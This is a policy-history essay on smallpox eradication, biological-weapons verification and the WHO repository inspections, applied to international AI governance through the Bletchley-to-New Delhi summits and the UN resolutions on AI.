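The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. In May 1958, at a meeting in Minneapolis, the Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov asked the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), to eradicate the disease worldwide. The Soviet Union had just returned to the assembly after a decade away. Manela recounts in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that Zhdanov began by quoting Thomas Jefferson. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan, and he argued that a global campaign would cost less than vaccinating for ever. Moscow offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which survives heat.

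The American delegation was unenthusiastic. The United States was paying for much of a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviets had no role, and each government suspected that the other's project was a bid for influence in poor countries. For several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field. By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation. Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show goodwill, and in May he promised American help to end smallpox by 1975.

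The American and Soviet governments supported the smallpox campaign for different reasons, and neither had to accept the other's. American officials told foreign audiences that the campaign was above Cold War rivalry, but at home one of them argued that communism spread where there was disease and poverty. Soviet leaders wanted to advertise the achievements of Soviet medicine, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the American think tank CSIS.

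*Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) reports that in 1966 a ten-year plan costing the WHO $2.4 million a year received 60 votes in the assembly, two more than it needed. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, became the programme's director. Moscow objected to his appointment at first because eradication had been a Soviet idea, but a Soviet official later told him that they had checked him out and would support him fully. Between 1958 and 1979 the Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion of the more than two billion vaccine doses that the campaign needed. The United States spent $32 million and sent more than 100 technical staff.

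Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, object that histories of the campaign give too much credit to a few Americans. Peru was free of endemic smallpox by 1955, and India ran pilot projects in every state in 1960 and 1961. Under the WHO's plan for the expanded campaign, only 30 per cent of an estimated $180 million was to come from international funds. They also found that the American delegation unsuccessfully proposed $10 million for the programme in 1963, which does not fit the usual account of American indifference before 1965. They argue persuasively that the campaign was a world programme to which the United States and the Soviet Union contributed, more than a joint venture between them. Still, Manela notes that only the Soviet Union had the factories to make so much vaccine.

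Zhdanov had proposed vaccinating whole populations, but Henderson's staff came to rely heavily on surveillance and containment. Every health centre reported its number of smallpox cases each week, even if it was zero. A team of two or three then went to each outbreak, vaccinated the people around it and searched for more cases. The virus spread through close contact, so a ring of immune people could stop it. In India, reports moved through the bureaucracy too slowly for this to work, so 130,000 health workers periodically searched the villages, and eventually every house, in ten-day sweeps. The early searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first search.

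### A result that nobody could hide or keep

Almost everyone without immunity who caught smallpox developed symptoms, including the rash, and only people with symptoms could pass it on. The virus could not survive unnoticed in animals because it had no animal host. In Indonesia, one worker could list the outbreaks over a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asking where they had seen it. Officials in Somalia concealed cases until they became epidemics, but could not do so for long. The last natural case occurred in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977. Searchers kept looking for two more years, an expert commission certified the eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly celebrated it in May 1980.

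Neither superpower could keep the benefits of smallpox eradication from the other. Both had eliminated the disease at home and were paying to keep it out. The United States had been spending $15–20 million a year on this, so by CSIS's figures it recovered the $32 million it spent on eradication in about two years. The vaccine was not secret, and donating it revealed nothing about any country's weapons.

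The vaccine's quality was also easy to check, because a laboratory could test a vial without seeing the factory. Dutch and Canadian laboratories helped the WHO test the vaccine, and found that perhaps 80 per cent or more of the supply meant for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. When some Soviet vaccine was found to be poor, Henderson raised this privately with Soviet officials and told his colleagues not to discuss it openly. The Soviets dealt with the problem without public embarrassment.

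Eradicating smallpox also made the virus a more effective weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating and new generations grew up without immunity.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The Convention sets no numerical limit, like the 150 kilotons of the nuclear test treaty, to separate permitted work from prohibited work.

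The Convention provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet government opposed inspections on its territory, and the American government did not insist on them. Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because his advisers considered them unreliable in battle and thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. A treaty committing other countries to do the same seemed worth having, even if nobody could check that they complied.

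Soon after signing, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that made some real medicines while developing weapons. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The FBI may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that it used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

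The programme also worked on smallpox. According to Not Even Past's *Small Pox*, a senior official of the programme revealed in 1992 that the Soviet Union had developed a highly lethal strain as a weapon and secretly stored a large amount of it. Alibek said the strain came from India, where a Soviet medical team had collected it while helping with eradication. If he was right, the Soviet government used its part in the health campaign to supply its weapons programme. This is a serious argument against assuming narrow technical cooperation is harmless, though it rests largely on one defector's word.

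### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, leaked anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because anthrax infects cattle and people can catch it by eating infected meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for much of the 1980s.

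Meselson's team could work in the city only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each person had been in the days before the outbreak. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran downwind from the military compound. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores. Even a child could recognise smallpox by its rash, but investigators could establish how 66 people had died in a large city only after the regime changed.

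The first solid evidence about Biopreparat came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Convention took effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, if each round lasts a year and cheating stays hidden for 14 years, the pact holds only if δ is at least the fourteenth root of 0.5, or about 0.95, and few governments give the future that much weight.

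### Visits that settled nothing

In January 1991 American and British specialists toured four Biopreparat sites. At VECTOR, a virus institute near Novosibirsk, a scientist told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox, which the WHO then allowed only in Moscow and Atlanta. Senior staff denied it. Soviet experts, including Alibek, visited American sites that December.

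Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak. In 1992, as president of Russia, he admitted that military work had caused the deaths, acknowledged that the weapons programme had continued in breach of the Convention, and ordered an end to it. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites and to work out rules for visiting military ones. Teams made several visits in 1993 and 1994. The sites the Russians chose included a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built for biological weapons during the Second World War.

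An old fermenter or a sealed room could support either side's suspicions. The visits did not establish that Russia had ended its biological weapons programme, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s. President Yeltsin had admitted to the programme, but the institutions beneath him did not necessarily share his wish to disclose it.

Members of the Convention had meanwhile begun to negotiate a protocol that would add compulsory declarations, routine visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. By 2001 the draft ran to about 200 pages. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support it, even with changes. He argued that inspectors would probably miss a violator, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and that the visits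 would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets.

Supporters of the protocol answered that it did not need to catch every violator, because the risk of exposure would make a secret programme harder and more expensive to run. The American objection was still serious, and it fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that a deal fails if the inspection needed to deter cheating would reveal too much. Other states also made agreement harder. Russia had pressed for lists of agents and threshold quantities that critics saw as loopholes, and China and Iran wanted to weaken Western export controls in return for accepting inspections, but it was the American rejection that ended the talks.

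Six weeks later the *New York Times* reported on secret American biodefence projects. In one, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. In another, the Pentagon assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts to see how easily terrorists could build one. Officials said both projects were defensive and therefore legal, which may well be true. If American inspectors had found the same things in Russia, Washington would probably not have accepted that explanation.

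The central difficulty with dual-use work, which serves both peaceful and hostile ends, is that inspectors can't determine its intent from the equipment they see. Even defenders testing a vaccine against a weapon need something like the weapon.

### The last two smallpox stores

Inspectors have had more success with a more limited task. The WHO authorises only two laboratories to keep the smallpox virus: the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and VECTOR, the institute where Kelly heard about secret smallpox work. Russia moved its collection there from Moscow in the 1990s.

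Since 2007 the WHO has had a mandate to inspect both sites every two years. The WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that independent experts usually visit after staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory for maintenance, so the experts can enter areas that are hard to reach when live virus is in use. They examine the building, staff training, emergency plans and security, and the WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. The host remains responsible. After a visit to Atlanta, WHO (2017) asked the CDC for an improvement plan within 30 days.

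The inspections have continued through the war in Ukraine. WHO teams visited VECTOR in October 2023 and November 2025. Before the 2023 visit, they had not been there since February 2019. The pandemic probably explains part of the gap, though a team visited Atlanta in May 2022.

The inspections have also continued since the United States broke with the WHO. The US health department's fact sheet *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* says that the country left on 22 January 2026, recalled its staff and stopped official participation in WHO technical groups. The WHO won't consider the withdrawal complete until the US pays its debts, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. Inspectors still visited the CDC from 27 April to 1 May and found nothing that required immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

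Russia and the United States both have reasons to keep admitting the inspection teams. Each would suffer from an accident at the other's store. Both also want to keep their virus for research, which many other countries have opposed, and a good inspection record helps them make their case. In 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

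The inspectors assess whether two declared laboratories are safe. They do not search for undeclared virus and could easily miss it. In July 2014, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room at a US government laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland (Time, *Smallpox Virus Found in Unsecured Government Lab*).

### The Tianjin guidelines

Chinese and American institutions agreed on laboratory conduct during the pandemic. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. The center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* describes them as ten principles that governments and institutions can adapt for their own codes of conduct. The principles include weighing the risk of misuse before and during a project and taking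 care over what to publish. They are voluntary, and nobody checks whether laboratories follow them.

Wang reports in *China proposes global code of conduct for biosecurity amid Covid-19* that the Chinese government took up the guidelines while it was quarrelling with Washington over the origins of Covid-19. China and Pakistan asked members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the guidelines at their 2022 review conference, but the conference did not endorse them.

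The guidelines then became a bargaining point. In August 2026 delegates in Geneva were considering a sentence that "acknowledged" them. The United States proposed deleting it. Iran suggested "take note", and China replied that it had already given up "endorse" and would accept nothing weaker than the current wording. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the analyst Richard Guthrie's account for CBW Events, gives no reason for the American proposal. The guidelines had American co-authors and created no obligations, so the United States may have been objecting less to their contents than to a diplomatic success for China. Scientists can still use the guidelines without the sentence, which is an advantage of an agreement that did not need governments.

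### Verification talks in 2026

Delegates at the same Geneva meeting were trying to revive verification. Members of the Convention set up a working group in 2022, which must report to their next review conference in 2027. The group decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. Guthrie says Russia and Iran were the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft report.

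The American position has been unclear. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Eleven months later his diplomats raised questions about language that would make verification "legally binding". They also objected to letting a fund for poorer members accept money from donors outside the Convention, such as the EU, though every other delegation that spoke was in favour.

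By the end of August delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, including almost all of a list of topics on verification. But the list is only an agenda for another working group, and provisional agreement binds nobody if the whole report fails. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on transfers of biological materials and technology as "deeply contested". Members were already divided over these controls in the 1990s. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The current working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

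Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have no trusted way to investigate accusations, so they have little protection against false ones. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, although UN disarmament officials said they knew of no such programme. Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, and only China voted with it. The United States has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests ended when the two sides measured an explosion together, but compliance with the Convention can't be checked by a comparable measurement.

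### How much of this applies to AI

A treaty against developing AI "for hostile purposes" would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. An inspector who watched a model find software flaws could not tell whether its owner meant to fix or exploit them. Governments would do better to agree on something more like the smallpox inspections, with a named site, a defined hazard and a host that wants to pass.

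The smallpox campaign is a weaker guide to AI safety cooperation. Nobody made money from smallpox, and no government openly wanted more of it, whereas every major power wants more capable AI. Eradication also had an end point, after which countries could stop paying for vaccination, but a government that judges one AI model safe still has to assess the next. Soviet vaccine could only protect people, while research on how AI could help someone make pathogens may show a rival where the dangerous knowledge lies.

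The weapons programme may make verification look harder than it would be for training large AI models. A few rooms are enough to grow anthrax, and they are much easier to hide than a data centre.

The Soviet Union apparently kept to the limit on nuclear tests, which other countries could roughly measure, but cheated on a vast scale over biological weapons, which they could not. Biopreparat therefore does not show that an authoritarian government will break every agreement it signs. Two treaties are too few to prove that detection made the difference, and Soviet leaders may have wanted biological weapons more than larger nuclear tests. An American negotiator would have been wrong to rely on Soviet good faith over biological weapons, but refusing to deal with Moscow at all would have meant giving up the limit on nuclear tests and 1.4 billion doses of vaccine.

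## Who attended and signed at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. Each ended with a declaration that required much less of governments than the nuclear and biological treaties had, with no inspectors or penalties. The United States and China each endorsed three of the four main declarations, though not the same three, and Russia endorsed only the last.

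### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. His invitation to China angered members of his own party. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that Truss, his predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She said that China had used technology to oppress millions, and that no reasonable person expected it to "abide by anything agreed at this kind of summit". Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement".

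Britain also had practical reasons to be cautious about inviting China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that the government had barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network and blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email software in 2021. Chatham House still favoured the invitation, because China was a leading AI power and already had detailed AI regulations. China's attendance was uncertain, since Washington had just tightened its controls on chip exports.

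Sunak told his critics that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to involve all the leading AI powers. His representative on AI, Matt Clifford, wrote that the discussion had to include "some countries with whom we have profound differences", as PoliticsHome reported. Even Bob Seely, a Conservative who had pushed for a harder line on Beijing, told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was broadly good news, though he worried that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". That worry is serious for joint research, but less so for a summit that mainly produced a public declaration.

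China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit. He spoke at the opening session, and his delegation asked for developing countries to have a larger say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). China then joined 27 other countries and the EU in endorsing the declaration, which the British government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The list of countries includes Ukraine but not Russia.

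The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Chinese government therefore endorsed a version of the concern about losing control of AI almost three years before Xi Jinping's first known mention of it. It also accepted several references to human rights, but these committed it to little because the declaration lets each government's approach differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

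Governments made modest promises to identify the risks they shared, develop their "respective" policies, support an international network of safety research, and meet again in 2024.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, backed a plan for testing new models. The British government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the plan, under which models should undergo tests for dangers to national security and public safety before and after release. Governments would build their own ability to run these tests and, where safe, share the results with other countries where the model would be used. The ten countries were the United States and nine of its close partners.

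China's part in that second day is unclear. British officials did not list Wu among the participants, and he was missing from the group photograph, but his ministry said that he attended the senior meeting. In Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023), the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". China took part in the coordination at Bletchley but not in the planned collaboration on testing, and the Chinese ministry would not say why. China may have refused, or Britain may never have seriously offered it a place.

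### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its two main texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). National leaders issued the Seoul Declaration on the first day. In it, the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley promised to "protect and promote democratic values" and agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes.

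The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which describes the dangers more precisely than any other summit text. The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or obtaining chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission. They accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of models built in their countries. They also planned to work out the level of capability at which these risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit.

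Chinese officials took part in the Seoul talks, but China did not sign the ministers' statement (Landi, 2024, *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*; MLex, 2024, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*). Landi gives no reason. The phrase "democratic values" is unlikely to be the reason, because it appears in the leaders' declaration and not in the ministers' statement. The ministers' statement does mention human rights, but China had accepted such references at Bletchley. A more likely obstacle is the part about outside evaluation and shared test data, which would have given foreigners more access to Chinese models. This is a guess, though, and a missing signature does not always mean an objection. Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and they too are missing from the ministers' list.

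At the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies committed to publishing safety frameworks and setting thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable. According to the UK government, the companies came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. At least one Chinese developer therefore accepted the idea of a risk threshold, although the Chinese government did not do so at the summit.

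Russia signed nothing in Seoul. It is unclear whether the organisers of the first three summits left Russia out or it stayed away. DW reports that Russia was not invited to a separate summit on military AI in Seoul that September because of its invasion of Ukraine. The same reason may well apply to the first three summits, since Ukraine signed at Bletchley, in Seoul and in Paris.

### Paris, February 2025

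France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and people from more than 100 countries came. The French had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains that "action" largely meant adopting AI. Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about AI's opportunities more than its dangers.

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). China is among the signatories, but the United States, Britain and Russia are not.

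US Vice-President JD Vance explained the American position in a speech. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) quotes him as saying that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He was attacking European rules on privacy and online content as well as China, which he did not name but plainly meant when he warned against cheap technology from "authoritarian regimes". According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he also told delegates he was "not here to talk about AI safety".

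According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, *The Times* had reported that the United States demanded that the statement not mention existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity), the environmental effects of AI, or the United Nations. The final statement leaves out existential risk, but it discusses energy use and cites UN agreements. Many people also suspected that the Trump administration disliked the language about diversity and inclusion.

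The British government had a different complaint. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration, but that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

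Not everyone believed the UK government's stated reason for refusing to sign. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says it is "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The trade group UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The official reason is at least consistent with the declaration, which never mentions national security.

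Whether a government signs a summit statement reveals little about its values. China signed the Paris statement, which calls for AI that is "human rights based", alongside France, Germany, Japan and India. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, though both had endorsed similar language at Bletchley and in Seoul. The United States objected to regulation and the United Kingdom to vagueness, and neither objection reflects a dispute between democracy and autocracy.

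### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the fourth summit from 16 to 20 February 2026, with representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Almost everybody signed the declaration this time. It had 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations by 21 February and 91 three days later, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports.

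*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) contains the declaration's text and an early list of 87 countries. The list includes the United States, Britain and China. It also includes Russia and Ukraine, which were at war with each other, and Israel and Iran.

Most of the declaration is about access to AI, skills, science, economic growth and energy efficiency. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "human rights", and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In the passage closest to the concerns of Bletchley, the signatories recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and welcome a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, which is voluntary to use.

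The promise to respect "national sovereignty" suited China and Russia, and the reference to "industry-led voluntary measures" suited the Trump administration. Developing countries got a text about sharing the benefits of AI, as the Chinese delegation had urged at Bletchley.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which brings the word "safe" back into the programme. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo (2026).

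### More signatures, less about danger

The table compares the broadest text from each summit. Britain made the same choices as the United States, and the EU endorsed all four.

| Text | Countries | US | China | Russia | Gravest danger it names | Mentions human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | No | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | No | "Severe risks", such as help with biological weapons or escape from human oversight | Yes |
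| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No | Risks to "information integrity" | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 on the early list | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No |

China had endorsed the warning about catastrophe in 2023, so its presence alone cannot explain why that warning disappeared. Nor does the disappearance prove that admitting more states weakens the focus on safety, because other things had changed by the Paris summit. The French hosts wanted a more cheerful subject, and the new American administration reportedly wanted existential risk left out. Most of the countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi also build no frontier models, so their governments have more reason to worry about getting access to AI than about how laboratories in California or Hangzhou test it.

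In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green call the Paris meeting a missed opportunity but welcome its move away from the "AI safety" talk of existential threats that marked Bletchley.

The number of governments involved probably did affect the New Delhi text, because a text that 87 governments endorse voluntarily can contain only what the least willing of them will accept. Russia or Iran may have been the least willing on human rights, given that China had twice accepted the phrase "human rights", and the United States may well have been the least willing on safety.

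An agreement about severe risks could be useful with fewer than 87 signatures. If the few countries that build frontier models agreed to test whether the models help people make biological weapons, that would protect people in other countries too. Summit participants have not tried to agree on such a text with the United States, China and Russia all taking part.

### A report that governments did not negotiate

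The summits also led to a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which no government had to sign. Britain proposed it at Bletchley, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became its chair. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025.

Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the International AI Safety Report as the work of 100 experts, with practical support from the British science ministry. Thirty countries, including Britain, China and the United States, had representatives on an advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report is meant to give policymakers what the UK government calls a "shared science-based understanding" of frontier risks, and it does not recommend policies.

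Government representatives commented on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decided what went in. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. Bengio's team could therefore record disagreements instead of negotiating vague wording to hide them. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the damage would be so great.

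A Chinese representative on the panel does not commit Beijing to anything. But negotiators from rival countries would at least have a common description of the evidence that neither side wrote alone, for instance on how far models can help someone make a pathogen. Because the writers are independent of governments, they also can't order a company or a military laboratory to show them an unreleased model.

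The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. China backed it. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back the second. The UN has also set up its own scientific panel on AI.

### Whether the declarations changed anything

ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized the countries at Bletchley in 2023 for agreeing about the risks without taking clear steps to regulate AI. Later events partly support this criticism. Ministers hoped to prepare proposals on severe-risk thresholds for Paris, but the Paris statement does not include them and only notes the "voluntary commitments" of the earlier summits. The American government that had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts left office in January 2025. Three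 weeks later its successor told delegates that it had not come to talk about safety, and neither text could stop it from changing course.

Truss had predicted that China would not abide by what it signed. The Bletchley Declaration is a poor test of that prediction because it commits its signatories to so little that it would be hard to break.

Cuéllar (2023), president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the Bletchley summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough" that laid the foundations for an international safety regime. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there, and the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes by the time of the Seoul summit. The summits also produced the companies' commitments and the scientific report. Some of this might have happened anyway, but the summits gave officials deadlines and a common list of tasks.

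China's part in this work was limited to the declarations, the scientific report and the company commitments. The institutes and their tests grew mainly out of the meetings for like-minded states. Chinese officials did meet their Western counterparts at Bletchley and in Seoul, which has some value. But none of the four declarations created a contact point for AI accidents or a joint test that included China, so the claim that summits open channels of communication rests mostly on conversations that ended with the summits.

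There is better evidence that the summits defined terms. Before Seoul, governments had no agreed description of what would make a model a severe risk. The Seoul ministers' wording about weapons and models escaping oversight is specific enough to design a test around, and China had already accepted the broader concerns behind it at Bletchley. Negotiators could offer Beijing that wording again without the rest of the Seoul statement, but neither later summit declaration included it.

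## Votes on AI at the UN General Assembly, and the bodies China and Russia lead

The hosts of the four summits chose whom to invite, but all 193 UN members have a seat and one vote each in the General Assembly. Russia, Iran and North Korea therefore take part whether or not other governments want them there. Interest in AI has also grown quickly in the Assembly, with 128 delegations raising it in the general debate of September 2026, compared with five in the debate four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

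### What a resolution can and cannot do

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can discuss almost any question, but most of what it adopts is advice. A government that votes for a resolution on AI takes on no legal duty to follow it, and the resolution cannot require a company to test a model or admit an inspector to a data centre. The Security Council can give binding orders, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them.

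The Assembly has power over the UN itself. It approves the budget, creates new bodies and appoints people to them. Its members can vote to set up a panel of scientists even when a powerful country objects, but governments don't have to comply with a vote that AI should respect human rights.

Members pass most texts by consensus, which in the Assembly means only that nobody asks for a vote. This custom is weaker than the consensus rule in the biological weapons talks, because any delegation can demand a vote, and on most subjects the side with more votes wins. Abstentions do not count towards either side.

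### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, by consensus on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft, 78/311, also by consensus, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. Both resolutions cover only civilian AI because the UN handles military uses separately.

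The American resolution is stronger on human rights than the Chinese one, which mentions them more briefly. It says governments must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and calls on them to stop using systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. Read literally, that would rule out some of the AI surveillance for which Western governments criticise China. China co-sponsored the resolution anyway, perhaps because nobody is responsible for deciding which systems do not comply. The state-run China News Service's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (2024) emphasised the demand that AI be "people-centred", a phrase Chinese officials also use.

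On safety, the American text encourages governments and companies to test systems before release, reduce the risks they find, let outsiders report flaws and misuse, and label content made by AI. It sets no level of danger at which a developer should withhold a system, and it mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The Chinese text adds very little on these subjects.

The resolution is mainly about access to AI. It calls on richer countries to share knowledge and to help poorer ones with training and infrastructure. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which Beijing could cite against American restrictions. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, explained the resolution by pointing to the widening gap in AI between rich and poor countries. He also criticised proposed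 American limits on investment in Chinese AI and urged Washington to lift them.

The United States and China each got their own priority into a UN text and accepted the other's, so their stated values did not prevent coordination. Both governments gave up very little, since neither text required China to change its surveillance or the United States to change its trade policy. The exchange also depended on an American government that wanted UN resolutions on AI.

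### A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue

In September 2024, UN members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, which called for a new scientific panel on AI and a new regular dialogue among governments. The compact was part of the Pact for the Future, which Russia tried to amend to state that the UN must not intervene in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment.

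Spain and Costa Rica then led negotiations on how the two bodies would work. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that an explicit limit to non-military AI appeared in the June 2025 draft. The Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The EU's speaker welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still insisted on capacity-building, or help for poorer countries to develop and run AI themselves.

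The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may be of the same nationality. Every year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. Like the experts who write the International AI Safety Report, they have no right to examine unreleased models.

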